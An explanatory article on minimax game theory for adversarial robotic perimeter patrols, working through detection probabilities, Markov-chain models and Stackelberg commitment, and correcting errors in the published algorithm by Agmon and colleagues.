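# Minimax detection in zero-sum patrolling games

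## Why predictable patrols fail, and the game theory needed to do better

In robotic patrolling, one or more mobile robots guard an area by repeatedly travelling through it. In adversarial patrolling, an attacker tries to get in unseen, and picks the place and the moment after studying how the robots move. The designer can use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what somebody else decides, to choose a patrol. For each possible patrol, the designer finds the spot where the attacker is least likely to be detected, then picks the patrol with the highest chance of detection at its weakest spot. The same models apply to human guards in museums, airports and container yards.

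*Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus, 2011) explains the difficulty with a closed fence 100 metres long. Four robots drive round it at one metre per second, evenly spaced and all in the same direction, so a robot passes every point once every 25 seconds. Four robots at that speed cannot visit every point more often. An attacker needs 20 seconds to get through. An attacker who knows the routine can always succeed by starting just after a robot passes, and will be through five seconds before the next one arrives.

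An attacker who knows nothing and starts at a random moment does much worse. The next robot is anywhere from 0 to 25 seconds away, so the robots catch the attacker with probability 20/25, or 80%. Only the attacker's information differs between the two cases. A fifth robot would cut the interval to 20 seconds and catch every attacker, informed or not. With four robots, Agmon and colleagues have them turn round at random from time to time. Even an attacker who knows the rule, including the exact probability of a turn, can't tell whether the robot that has just passed is about to come back.

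The 20 seconds in this example are the penetration time. The detection probability of a point is the chance that a robot finds an attacker there before the penetration time is over, and the smallest detection probability over all the attacks open to the attacker is the patrol's guarantee. The clockwork patrol has a guarantee of zero. (A closed loop like this one usually goes by the name of perimeter, while "fence" on its own means an open line with two ends.)

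### Visiting often and detecting attackers

Most early work on robot patrols aimed for frequent visits, usually measured by idleness, the time since a robot last visited a place. In 2004, Chevaleyre's *Theoretical Analysis of the Multi-agent Patrolling Problem* studied how to minimize the worst idleness, the longest time any place goes unvisited. If a robot shuttles between two places one minute apart, the worst idleness is two minutes. For a single robot on a larger map, Chevaleyre showed that the best plan is to repeat the shortest closed route through all the places. Several robots can share such a route by spreading out along it, as on the 100-metre fence. On a ring of six places, two robots circling this way have a worst idleness of three steps, compared with four if each robot goes back and forth over its own half.

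Frequency-based patrols are deterministic by nature, as Agmon points out in *Robotic Strategic Behavior in Adversarial Environments*, and random movement provably reduces how often they visit each place. The two aims sometimes coincide. If the robots can return to every place within its penetration time, as the fifth robot allows them to, a regular schedule catches every attack. Accordingly, Basilico (2022), in *Recent Trends in Robotic Patrolling*, finds the line between adversarial and non-adversarial methods less sharp than one might expect. The aims conflict when there are too few robots to return to every place in time.

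Patrol theory goes back to the 1970s. According to *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (Mellor, Glazebrook and colleagues, 2026), much of the early work allocated police patrols on the assumption that the crime rate in each place was known and that criminals did not react to the patrol. *A Formal Framework for Mobile Robot Patrolling in Arbitrary Environments with Adversaries* (Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni, 2009) describes how Praveen Paruchuri, Milind Tambe and others later treated security schedules as a game against an attacker who watches first. A variant of their approach was used for checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport. In May 2008, *Multi-Robot Perimeter Patrol in Adversarial Settings* (Agmon, Kraus and Kaminka) introduced the fence example and a first method for choosing the random turns. A companion paper, *The Impact of Adversarial Knowledge on Adversarial Planning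 in Perimeter Patrol* (Agmon, Sadov and colleagues), considered attackers who know less. In 2009, *Leader-Follower Strategies for Robotic Patrolling in Environments with Arbitrary Topologies* (Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni) extended the work from loops to maps of any shape. Two papers from 2011 gave the subject much of its present form. Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus published the full account of the perimeter problem, and *Patrolling games* (Alpern, Morton and Papadaki) brought the problem into operations research as a zero-sum game on a network.

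Randomness alone does not make a good patrol, though. In *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025) tested four patrol methods against simulated attackers on three maps, with teams of one to twelve robots. Three of the methods try to keep idleness low. In the fourth, each robot picks a neighbouring place at random, avoiding those that its teammates have announced. The attack from the fence example, which starts as soon as a robot leaves, succeeded in 25% of trials against the random patrol, where robots often go straight back, and in 57% against one of the other three. But an attacker program that learned by watching got through the random patrol 74% of the time, compared with 64 to 71% for the rest. The random robots sometimes left large areas unvisited for long periods, and the program learned to wait for these gaps.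 So a designer has to decide how the robots should randomise, and game theory can help with that choice.

### Zero-sum games, mixed strategies and the minimax theorem

Imagine one guard and two gates too far apart to watch together. The guard stands at one gate and the attacker tries one. At gate A the guard notices everybody. At gate B the light is bad, and a guard standing there misses half of those who come through. The detection probabilities are:

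| | Attack at gate A | Attack at gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at gate A | 1 | 0 |
| Guard at gate B | 0 | 1/2 |

The guard wants the detection probability to be high, and the attacker wants it to be low. If the guard's payoff is this probability and the attacker's payoff is its negative, the two add up to zero in every cell, so the game is zero-sum. That no longer holds if the two sides care about different things, for example if a thief wants the painting that the museum values least. The 2009 framework by Basilico and colleagues allows for such cases.

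A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as "stand at gate A". A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over pure strategies. Suppose the guard rolls a die, goes to gate A on a one or a two, and otherwise goes to gate B. An attack at A then fails with probability 1/3, and an attack at B fails with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so the guard guarantees a 1/3 chance of stopping the attack at either gate. If the guard tosses a fair coin instead, the probabilities become 1/2 at A and 1/4 at B, so the attacker will choose B and the guarantee falls to 1/4. Alpern and colleagues warn that splitting time equally among targets may be a poor plan, and this is a small example. The guard should spend more time at the gate where he sees less. Mellor and colleagues prove a rule of the same form for a patroller who can switch between places instantly and wants to find the attacker as soon as possible.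 The patroller should give each place a share of effort inversely proportional to the detection rate there.

The guard's calculation is a maximin. The guard finds the lowest detection probability the attacker can force against each patrol strategy, then chooses the strategy for which it is highest. The attacker's calculation is a minimax. The attacker finds the highest detection probability the guard can reach against each attack strategy, then chooses the one for which it is lowest. With pure strategies, the two values differ. The guard can secure only 0, because each position leaves the other gate open, while the lowest the attacker can hold the guard to is 1/2, by always attacking at B. With mixed strategies, the two values are equal. If the attacker picks gate A with probability 1/3 and gate B with probability 2/3, the guard catches the attacker one time in three from either position.

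John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this is no accident. If each side has finitely many pure strategies and may mix them freely, then

max over guard's mixtures of (min over attacks) = min over attacker's mixtures of (max over guard's positions).

The common number is the value of the game, here 1/3. Patrolling papers sometimes call their approach "minmax" because it minimises the attacker's best chance of success, which is the same as maximising the smallest detection probability.

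The theorem also gives a way to check whether strategies are optimal. Any mixed strategy for the guard gives a lower bound on the value, and any mixed strategy for the attacker gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are equal, neither side can improve. Alpern and colleagues apply this to a guard patrolling a building with n rooms, where an attack takes m periods. The guard can pick a room at random and wait there, which guarantees a detection probability of at least 1/n. The attacker can fix a time and pick a room at random. Since no patrol reaches more than m rooms in m periods, the value is at most m/n. With ten rooms and a three-period attack, the value is therefore between 10% and 30%.

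The condition that both sides may mix freely matters for robots because designers often restrict them to a simple family of movements. Suppose the guard may only stand at A, stand at B or toss a fair coin between them. The guard's best guarantee is now 1/4, but the attacker still cannot push the detection probability below 1/3 without knowing which of the three rules the guard has picked. The maximin is still a true guarantee within the family, but it no longer has to equal the minimax.

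### Nash equilibrium and commitment

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own strategy. In the gate game, the two mixtures with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 form a Nash equilibrium. Against the attacker's mixture, both gates give the guard an expected payoff of 1/3, and against the guard's mixture, both gates give the attacker the same risk. The attacker has to mix because the guard would always stand at gate A if the attacker always came there.

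For this reason, Agmon and colleagues' description of their perimeter patrol as an equilibrium is a little misleading. Their attacker always goes to the weakest point, and robots free to respond would drive straight there. The patrol is better described as a commitment. A player commits by fixing a strategy first and letting the opponent respond, as in a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, game. Agmon describes the patrol this way in the 2017 overview, where the robots lead and the attacker observes and follows.

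If the guard announces the rule for the die, the attacker still gets caught one time in three, so revealing the probabilities does not lower the guarantee in a zero-sum game with free mixing. If the guard announces the result of the roll, the guarantee falls to zero. The timing of the random choices matters for the same reason. Basilico and colleagues object to models in which the patroller draws a whole route at random and then follows it, because an attacker can watch the first part and time the attack accordingly. For instance, once a guard on a round of ten rooms has left room 4, the attacker knows that nobody will be back until the guard has visited the other nine. Robots that make a fresh random choice at every step do not reveal this.

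### Markov chains with an absorbing state

A Markov chain is the standard model for movement of this kind. It consists of a list of states and, for each state, the probabilities of the next one, which depend only on the current state. If a robot can step either way at any time, the state is its position, but if it has to turn around before going back, the state also includes its heading.

Suppose a corridor has three segments, numbered 0, 1 and 2 from left to right, and an attacker in segment 0 needs three time steps to complete the attack. The robot starts in segment 1. From there it steps left or right with probability 1/2 each, and from segment 2 it can only step back to 1. What is the chance that it reaches segment 0 in time?

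The robot finds the attacker on the first step with probability 1/2, and otherwise ends up in segment 2. The second step brings it back to segment 1. On the third step it again has a 1/2 chance of finding the attacker, which adds 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and brings the total detection probability to 3/4.

This calculation treats segment 0 as an absorbing state, one that the chain never leaves once it has entered, because the robot's first visit ends the attack. If the robot instead left segment 0 and carried on, the chance of finding it there at the end of the third step would be only 1/2, and the calculation would miss half of the cases in which the robot had caught the attacker on the first step.

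If the probability of a step to the left is p, the same reasoning gives a detection probability of p + (1 − p)p, or 2p − p², which is a polynomial in p. For longer stretches, a computer can put the transition probabilities in a square table (a matrix) and multiply it by itself once for every time step.

### Polynomial time and NP-hardness

The 2011 perimeter algorithm runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Its running time grows as the fourth power of the number of segments between neighbouring robots, so doubling that number multiplies the running time by about sixteen. Listing every possible route takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the route. A robot with two choices at each step has about a million routes of 20 steps and about a trillion of 40.

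NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution to a "yes" case in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The best-known example in patrolling is the travelling salesman problem, which looks for the shortest round trip through a set of places. Checking that a given trip is shorter than 50 kilometres only requires adding up its legs, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds the shortest trip. The best single-robot patrol for worst idleness is exactly such a trip, so frequency-based patrolling is at least as hard.

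Most researchers think NP-hard problems cannot be solved in polynomial time, but the question, known as P versus NP, has been open since 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports proofs from November 2026 of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, but still calls P ≠ NP a conjecture.

An NP-hardness result applies to a whole class of inputs, and it doesn't rule out approximations or easy special cases. Chevaleyre uses a method by Nicos Christofides that finds a round trip at most one and a half times as long as the shortest, in time that grows with the cube of the number of places. On a perimeter, the shortest round trip is the perimeter itself, so no search is needed.

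## Stating the patrol as a zero-sum game and choosing what to optimise

Agmon and colleagues model perimeter patrols in equal time steps. The designer has to decide how long the segments are, how long an attack takes, how the robots move, what the attacker knows and what each side wants, and a careless choice can make a useless patrol look perfect.

### Segments, robots and attacker

The perimeter consists of N segments, each of which a robot crosses and scans in one step, so segments are shorter where the robots move more slowly. Suppose that 20 metres of the 100-metre fence run through mud, where the robots move at only half a metre per second. With one-second steps, the muddy part becomes 40 segments of half a metre and the rest becomes 80 segments of one metre. Later calculations can then ignore the mud and use a ring of 120 segments.

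The penetration time t is a whole number of the same steps and is equal for all segments. Long steps can make the model overstate a patrol's guarantee. With five-second steps, the original fence has 20 segments with a robot in every fifth one, and the 20-second attack lasts four steps. Robots on a fixed circuit enter every segment within four steps, so the model gives the clockwork patrol a guarantee of 1, although its guarantee on the real fence is zero. This happens because the model counts a catch as soon as a robot enters the segment, when the attacker may still be five seconds away at the far end. Rounding the attack down to three steps avoids the error. Agmon and colleagues also want the steps to be as short as possible, because longer ones make the analysis less accurate.

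The k robots are identical and all move at the same time. A directional robot goes straight on with probability p. Otherwise it turns round, which normally takes one step, during which it stays in its segment. An omnidirectional robot, such as one on rails, steps one way round the perimeter with probability p and the other way with probability 1 − p. The patrol is memoryless, meaning that earlier moves have no influence on the next one. Because the movement parameter p is also the same in every segment and at every step, it describes the patrol completely.

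The robots stand d = N/k segments apart, face the same way and turn together. Agmon and colleagues argue that this formation is best against an attacker who can see it. A robot is less likely to reach a distant segment in time than a near one, and the gaps between robots always add up to N. If two robots move closer together, some other gap widens, and the attacker will go there. To turn together, the robots must share their random choices, either by radio or by starting identical random number generators from the same seed. The seed must then stay secret because anyone who has it can predict every turn.

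The attacker makes one attempt, choosing the segment and the moment, and must stay in that segment for t steps. A full-knowledge attacker knows the number of robots, their positions and headings, how they move and the value of p, but not their future random choices. Since an attack in a robot's own segment fails at once, only the d − 1 empty segments between two robots matter. The robots report an intruder and carry on patrolling, so several attacks can be treated as separate games.

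The model must also specify exactly when the attack happens. In *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Kůr, Musil and Řehák, 2025), the attacker can see where the patroller is heading as soon as it sets off and can strike then, already knowing the first move that counts towards detection. In the perimeter model, the attacker strikes before the robots choose their next move, so a guarantee from one model does not carry over to the other.

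The payoffs are the same as in the gate game: the detection probability for the robots and its negative for the attacker.

### The objective and two ways to reach it

Let Dᵢ(p) be the detection probability in segment i when the robots use movement parameter p. The designer looks for

max over p from 0 to 1 of (min over empty segments i of Dᵢ(p)).

The inner minimum is the patrol's guarantee. The formula includes the place of the attack but not its time, because the attacker gains nothing by waiting. The robots keep their formation and choose afresh at every step, so the attacker always faces the same situation or its mirror image.

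Agmon and colleagues call this a zero-sum game but don't use the usual tools for finding an equilibrium. For the two gates, one could list all pure strategies in a table and look for the best mixture. A patrol has no such short table because its pure strategies are endless routes and the attacker can strike at any point along them. Basilico and colleagues, whose robot moves on a map of any shape, instead solve for the probability of every move between neighbouring places, using programs whose running time can grow exponentially.

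On a perimeter the problem is much smaller. Once p is fixed, the attacker's best reply is the segment with the smallest of d − 1 detection probabilities, and the designer has only p to choose. Agmon and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm for this case alone, which first computes the functions Dᵢ(p) and then finds the best p in polynomial time. A designer with a different aim can keep the first step and replace the second. For an attacker who picks an empty segment at random, for instance, Agmon and colleagues suggested in 2008 that the designer maximise the average detection probability instead of the smallest.

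The tailored algorithm gives the best p and its guarantee for any number of coordinated robots, but not how much a more sophisticated kind of patrol could gain. A full solution of the game would show this, because the attacker's mixed strategy sets an upper bound on what any patrol can guarantee. The algorithm also needs a boundary with a simple shape. Ward and colleagues note that keeping the robots on a line or loop lets researchers treat several robots directly, but strictly limits the environment. That limit seems acceptable for a fence round a depot, but the inside of a building requires the slower methods.

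### When random turns are worth having

Random turns help only for a certain range of penetration times. Suppose directional robots all face clockwise and need one step to turn. Within t steps, the robot at the anticlockwise end of a gap can reach the t segments ahead of it. The robot at the other end must turn first, so it can reach only the t − 1 segments behind it. Together they can reach 2t − 1 segments, and the gap has d − 1. If t is less than d/2, at least one segment is out of reach, and the attacker can get through there whatever the robots do.

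At the upper end, robots on a fixed circuit visit all d − 1 empty segments within d − 1 steps. With a penetration time of d − 1 or more they catch everybody and have no reason to turn. The useful range is therefore

d/2 ≤ t ≤ d − 2,

as in the 2008 paper. If turning takes τ steps, the lower limit becomes (d − 1 + τ)/2. For omnidirectional robots, τ is zero.

The range can also be expressed as a number of robots. With 100 segments and a penetration time of 20 steps, randomising is worthwhile for three or four robots. Two robots are 50 segments apart and cannot reach every segment in time, while five are 20 apart and need no random turns.

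The two papers give different limits on t. The 2011 paper gives (d + τ)/2 ≤ t < d. Both papers define d as N/k, but the 2011 limits are right only if d is the number of empty segments between two robots, which is one less than N/k. It must also have this meaning in a result that appears in both papers, a guarantee of 0.423 for d = 9 and t = 8. If the robots were nine segments apart, a fixed circuit would cover the eight empty segments between them in eight steps and the guarantee would be 1. Within the useful range, the guarantee for an attack of eight steps falls from 0.423 with nine empty segments to 0.05 with fifteen.

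### The ring example and the secret coin

A small case that is easier to follow by hand has one robot for every five segments of the perimeter and a penetration time of three steps. Segment numbers run clockwise from a robot in segment 1, so segments 2 to 5 are empty and the next robot is just beyond segment 5. Here d is 5 and the useful range runs from 2.5 to 3, so directional robots gain from turning at random only when the penetration time is three steps. The 100-metre fence also becomes this case with five-second steps, after the rounding.

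If omnidirectional robots always go clockwise, they visit segments 2, 3 and 4 in three steps and miss segment 5. If they always go anticlockwise, the next robot comes back through 5, 4 and 3, and they miss segment 2, so the minimum detection probability is zero under either rule.

Now let the robots toss a coin before they start, keep the result secret, and go clockwise for ever on heads and anticlockwise for ever on tails. The detection probabilities for an attack that begins before the first move are:

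| | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 | Segment 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always clockwise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always anticlockwise | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Secret coin | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Choosing the direction by coin flip guarantees a detection probability of 1/2 against an attacker who strikes before seeing a move. Directional robots that start facing clockwise achieve the same probability, although on tails they lose a step turning around and reach only segments 5 and 4.

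An attacker who waits for one move learns the result of the toss. If the robots have just gone from segment 1 to segment 2, the attacker enters segment 1. The next robot needs four steps to reach it and the attacker needs only three, so the detection probability is 0. It is also 0 if the coin came up tails. The guarantee against a full-knowledge attacker is therefore 0, the same as for the clockwork patrol.

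A better random choice of routes has the same weakness. Suppose omnidirectional robots choose with equal probability between three steps clockwise, three steps anticlockwise, and one step clockwise followed by two anticlockwise. The last route covers segments 2 and 5, so every segment has a detection probability of 2/3. This is the best possible against an attacker who strikes before the first move, because an attacker who picks segments 2 and 5 with probability 1/3 each and segments 3 and 4 with probability 1/6 each is caught by any three-step route with probability at most 2/3. But if the robots draw a new route every three steps, an attacker who sees a route begin anticlockwise knows the next two moves, since only one of the three routes begins that way. An attack just behind a robot then always succeeds.

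A memoryless patrol with p strictly between 0 and 1 avoids this by drawing each move separately, so even an attacker with full knowledge risks being detected in every segment of the ring.

### Attackers with preferences

So far the attacker has cared only about getting through. Basilico and colleagues object that the perimeter method works only for a ring whose segments all take equally long to penetrate and are equally valuable to the defender. They add that the resulting patrol is optimal only if the intruder has no preference among segments. A burglar, for example, may accept a greater risk of being caught at the segment nearest the safe.

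The guarantee holds despite this objection because it is the smallest detection probability anywhere on the perimeter. An attacker who prefers another segment faces at least that risk, so the designer doesn't need to know the attacker's preferences.

A designer who ignores the attacker's preferences may lose the chance to exploit them. The guard with two gates stops one attacker in three by mixing, whichever gate the attacker wants. If the guard knows that the attacker only wants what is behind gate A, the guard can stand there all day and stop every attempt. The guarantee of 1/3 is still correct, but the mixed patrol is a poor choice once the guard has that information.

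An example in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) shows how much a defender can lose by optimising for the worst case, or by relying on a wrong prediction of the attacker's choice. A defender can cover one of three targets at a time. The attacker values all three equally, but the defender gains 1, 2 or 3 from a capture at the first, second or third target, and nothing from a successful attack. To get the best worst case, the defender covers them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, and expects 6/11 wherever the attack comes. But this attacker will go wherever the coverage is thinnest. A defender who is sure of this can cover all three almost equally, with slightly less at the third, and expect very nearly 1. If the defender is wrong and the attacker chooses the first target, the same coverage yields only about 1/3.

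The choice of objective therefore depends on how much the designer knows. Mellor and colleagues defend the worst-case objective by arguing that, in many applications, the patroller does not know where an attack is likely. That would be hard to dispute for a new site, but a museum that has lost the same kind of object three times has some evidence about likely targets.

The defender's own preferences are easier to handle because the defender knows them. Kůr and colleagues assign each target a value and multiply it by the probability that the patroller does not arrive in time. The defender then minimises the largest expected loss, again without needing to know what the attacker wants. Suppose a guard sees equally well at two gates, with goods worth 3 behind gate A and 1 behind gate B. Splitting the time equally guarantees the highest minimum detection probability, 1/2, but the expected loss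 from an attack at A is then 1.5. If the guard spends three quarters of the time at A, the expected loss is 3/4 at either gate, but the minimum detection probability falls to 1/4. Agmon and colleagues left such unequal values to future work.

Aiming to detect an attack before a deadline makes sense against a burglar who has to pick a lock, because nothing is lost until the lock opens. For a fire or a leaking fuel tank, Kůr and colleagues instead measure the loss as the damage per unit of time multiplied by the expected time until the patroller's next visit. Mellor and colleagues likewise minimise the expected time for which a hidden eavesdropping device or a contaminated water supply goes unnoticed. The best patrol for one of these aims may not be the best for another.

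Basilico and colleagues also let the intruder stay away, for a payoff of 0. An intruder who attacks gains the target's value if successful and incurs a penalty if caught. With a detection probability of 1/3, the intruder gains on average from attacking only if the penalty is less than twice the target's value. Even a modest guaranteed detection probability can therefore deter an intruder who faces a large enough penalty. The patroller gets the same payoff from a capture as from no attack. With a bonus for captures, it might prefer risking an attack to preventing one. Basilico and colleagues' game is no longer zero-sum, and the perimeter model cannot represent deterrence because its attacker always tries once.

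### What the leader gains by committing

Once the payoffs no longer add up to zero, it is less obvious that the robots should fix their strategy first and let the attacker study it. Korzhyk and colleagues give a small game in which doing so pays. The leader chooses a row and the follower a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

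If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays a, which is better than b in either column. The follower therefore plays c, and the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to a coin toss between a and b, the follower expects 1/2 from either column. If the follower then picks d, the leader gets 2.5 on average. The leader then does better by committing, even though this means playing the worse row, b, half the time.

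In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) proved that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The result assumes that a follower with several equally good replies picks the one that is best for the leader. The leader can usually induce that choice by changing the probabilities slightly, for example by playing b slightly more than half the time in the game above.

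The leader can always commit to the strategy from the best Nash equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best reply to it, so the leader gets at least the equilibrium payoff. Committing to a different strategy may give the leader more, but not in a zero-sum game where players can mix freely. The 2010 version, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, adds that most of the conclusions fail with three or more players. A coordinated team of robots can count as one player, but two intruders with separate aims cannot.

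A patrolling game has no fixed end, and a patrol could in principle depend on everything the robot has done so far. Basilico and colleagues therefore let the robot's next move depend only on its last l moves, for some fixed l. The intruder either stays out or picks a target and a sequence of recent moves, and enters the target as soon as the robot has made those moves. Under this restriction, they prove that a patroller who commits to a strategy does at least as well as in a sequential equilibrium, a stricter form of Nash equilibrium for games played over time. The theorem only compares patrols with the same l, so a patroller with a longer memory might still do better.

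The result also assumes that the attacker observes the strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues asked what happens if the defender is unsure of this. In one example, a single guard covers either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together, and the attacker is interested only in the first two. An attacker who cannot observe the strategy expects the guard to be at the first pair all the time and attacks target 2, so the defender loses 2. By openly spending half the time at the other pair, the guard draws the attacker to target 1, and the defender gets 9.5. The difference disappears if the guard may cover one target of a pair without the other. The best commitment is then also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the defender can use it without knowing whether the attacker is watching.

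Robots on patrol cannot skip a segment on the way to the next one, and the attacker can act while the patrol is under way. *Patrolling security games* (Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni, 2012) shows that, for these reasons, patrolling games do not reduce to the security games studied earlier. A result about guards and targets therefore needs a new proof before a designer can rely on it for a patrol.

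## Computing the chance of detection at each point of a perimeter

Agmon and colleagues prove that the team gets its best guarantee when the robots keep equal distances between them and turn simultaneously. Because all the gaps between robots are then alike, the designer only needs to calculate the detection probabilities for one gap.

### Equal spacing

The proof starts with a single robot. A robot cannot skip segments, so by the time it reaches the third segment, it has already visited the first two. Its chance of reaching a segment within the penetration time therefore never rises with distance. Suppose an omnidirectional robot steps in each direction with probability 1/2 and the penetration time is three steps. The robot reaches the adjacent segment in time with probability 5/8, either on its first step or by stepping away, back, and then in. It reaches the second segment with probability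 1/4 and the third with probability 1/8.

If one of two neighbouring robots moves a step closer to the other, the probability of detection rises at one or more points between them and falls at none. The move also lengthens a gap elsewhere on the perimeter.

If two of these robots patrol a ring of ten segments and are five steps apart on both sides, the smallest detection probability is 3/8. If they are four steps apart on one side and six on the other, it is 1/2 in the short gap and 1/4 in the long one. The attacker chooses the long gap, so the uneven spacing lowers the guaranteed detection probability from 3/8 to 1/4.

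Equal spacing is best because it makes the longest gap as short as possible. If N is not a multiple of k, the gaps can't all be equal, and the longest one determines the guarantee. The designer can usually avoid this by making the time steps slightly longer or shorter.

### Simultaneous turns

Robots that start evenly spaced stay evenly spaced only if they move together. If each robot on the ring of ten tosses its own coin, two neighbours step away from each other with probability 1/4, and the distance between them grows from five steps to seven. If they do so twice in a row, they are nine steps apart, and neither can reach the middle two of the eight segments between them within three steps. An attacker who can see the robots can wait for this to happen, so the guaranteed chance of detection is zero.

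The proof compares equal spacing with all other ways of placing k robots on N segments, and robots that move together with robots that move apart. It assumes that the robots are identical and use the same fixed movement parameter. It does not cover robots that remember earlier moves, or robots that deliberately vary the gaps between them and choose their moves to suit. For example, two robots seven steps apart could agree to drive towards each other and scan all six segments between them in three steps, so a longer gap does not always mean a lower detection probability. They would also be driving away from the segments behind them, so such a scheme may well be no better overall, but ruling it out would take a different argument.

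Real robots may have trouble staying synchronized. In 2012, Agmon, Stone and colleagues still called it an open question whether such tight coordination is practical, and they ran patrol experiments with a team of mobile robots.

### Why the chances of two neighbours add up

An attacker between two robots can be detected by either of them. In the ring example, segment 3 is two steps clockwise from the robot in segment 1 and three steps anticlockwise from the next robot. The first robot reaches segment 3 when the team is two steps clockwise of its starting position, and the other reaches it when the team is three steps anticlockwise of that position. It would take at least seven steps for both robots to reach the segment, so they can't both do so during an attack that lasts three.

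On any perimeter, if the penetration time t is in the useful range, at most one of the two neighbouring robots can reach a given segment in time. After one robot has reached the segment, the team must move back d steps before the other gets there, and t is at most d − 2. The detection probability is therefore the sum of the two robots' separate chances of arriving in time. With p = 1/2, segment 3 has a detection probability of 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8.

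If the two robots moved independently, the detection probability would be lower. Both would arrive with probability 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, and the second visit would be wasted, so the chance that at least one arrives would be 3/8 − 1/32 = 11/32. The chance that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, and coordinated robots reach that maximum of 3/8 because they never both arrive.

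In 2008 Agmon and colleagues added the probabilities. The 2011 proof starts from the formula for independent robots, which subtracts the product of the two probabilities, and then states that this product is zero. In the example the product is 1/32, but the probability of both robots arriving is zero, so the final result is still correct.

### Building the Markov chain

In the three-segment corridor, the robot moved and the attacker's segment was the absorbing state. Doing the same on a perimeter would take a new Markov chain for every segment the attacker might choose. Agmon and colleagues need only one chain, because they treat the robots as fixed and let the attacker's segment move. If the robots drive one step clockwise, the effect is the same as if the segment moved one step anticlockwise towards them.

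Let a be the number of steps clockwise from a robot to the attacker's segment. The next robot is then d − a steps away on the other side. The distance a can be any whole number from 1 to d − 1. A directional robot also has a heading, so each distance has two states, one for each heading. With one more state for detection, there are 2d − 1 states, or nine in the ring example.

If turning takes one step, the transitions are:

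| Current state | Next state with probability p | Next state with probability 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| Distance a, robots facing clockwise | Distance a − 1, facing clockwise | Distance a, facing anticlockwise |
| Distance a, robots facing anticlockwise | Distance a + 1, facing anticlockwise | Distance a, facing clockwise |
| Detected | Detected | Detected |

A robot at distance 0 or d is in the attacker's segment, so any move to either distance goes instead to the detected state, which is absorbing.

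Segment 4 of the ring example shows how this works. It starts at distance 3, with the robots facing clockwise. Here, q = 1 − p.

1. After one step, the segment is at distance 2 with the robots still facing clockwise (probability p), or at distance 3 with the robots facing anticlockwise (probability q).
2. After two steps, it is at distance 1 with the robots facing clockwise (probability p²), or at distance 4 with the robots facing anticlockwise (probability qp). In all other cases it is too far from both robots for a detection on the last step.
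3. On the third step, the robots go straight on with probability p. This adds p³ from the first case and qp² from the second.

The detection probability is p³ + qp² = p²(p + q) = p². A matrix does this kind of calculation for all segments at once. The matrix M has a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and its power Mᵗ gives the transition probabilities for t steps. The detection probability for distance a with the robots facing clockwise is the entry of Mᵗ in the row for that state and the "detected" column. If the robots are facing anticlockwise when the attack begins, the probabilities are mirrored.

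The program leaves p as a symbol, so each result is a polynomial in p of degree at most t. The designer can try any value of p without running the chain again, and can look for the value that maximizes the smallest detection probability.

### The cost of the calculation

Agmon and colleagues call this procedure FindFunc. The matrix M has about 2d rows and 2d columns, but most of its entries are zero. Apart from the "detected" column, each column has only two nonzero entries, because only two states lead to any given state. Each of the roughly (2d)² entries of a product therefore takes about two multiplications, and t steps take a number of operations proportional to td². Since t is less than d, the total grows no faster than d³, or O(d³). Multiplying full matrices of this size the ordinary way would take about (2d)³ multiplications per step, or t(2d)³ in total.

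The 2008 version has the same order of growth but doesn't compute a matrix power. For each starting segment, it fills in a table of the probability of being in each state after each step. Filling in these tables takes d(2d + 2)(t + 1) operations. Agmon and colleagues chose this method because they believed that computing Mᵗ would take exponential time, but the 2011 count shows that it doesn't.

In both counts, an operation on a whole polynomial is one step. A polynomial of degree t has up to t + 1 coefficients, so the number of ordinary additions and multiplications can grow as d⁴.

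A programmer can avoid most of this work, because only the "detected" column of Mᵗ matters. The calculation starts with no time left, when the probability of detection is 1 for the detected state and 0 for all others, and works backwards. The chance of detection from a state with s + 1 steps left is p times the chance from one successor state with s steps left, plus q times the chance from the other. This takes about 2d updates per time step instead of 4d², so the number of polynomial operations grows only as d².

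### Errors to avoid when programming it

The printed pseudocode for FindFunc does not produce the right matrix. In the version by Agmon and colleagues, one line puts the probability p in column max{i + 1, 2d + 1} of row i. Since i is never more than 2d, this is always the last column, so every state would lead to detection in one step with probability p. The next line puts 1 − p in column min{1, i − 2}, which does not exist for the first two rows and is column 1 for all others. Swapping "max" and "min" would not fix the pseudocode, because the same rule would still apply to both headings. The pseudocode and the text also disagree on which entry of the starting vector should be 1. Programming the transitions in the table above is safer.

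The meaning of d also needs care. In the 2011 paper, the limits on t, the diagram of the chain and the pseudocode's matrix of 2d + 1 rows make sense only if d is the number of empty segments between two robots, not N/k. The 2008 procedure mixes the two meanings. It goes through d − 1 starting segments, but its rule for detection by the second robot refers to segment d.

If a program takes d as the number of empty segments, entering d = 5 for the ring example produces a ring with six segments per robot. For omnidirectional robots with p = 1/2, the smallest detection probability is then 1/4 instead of 3/8.

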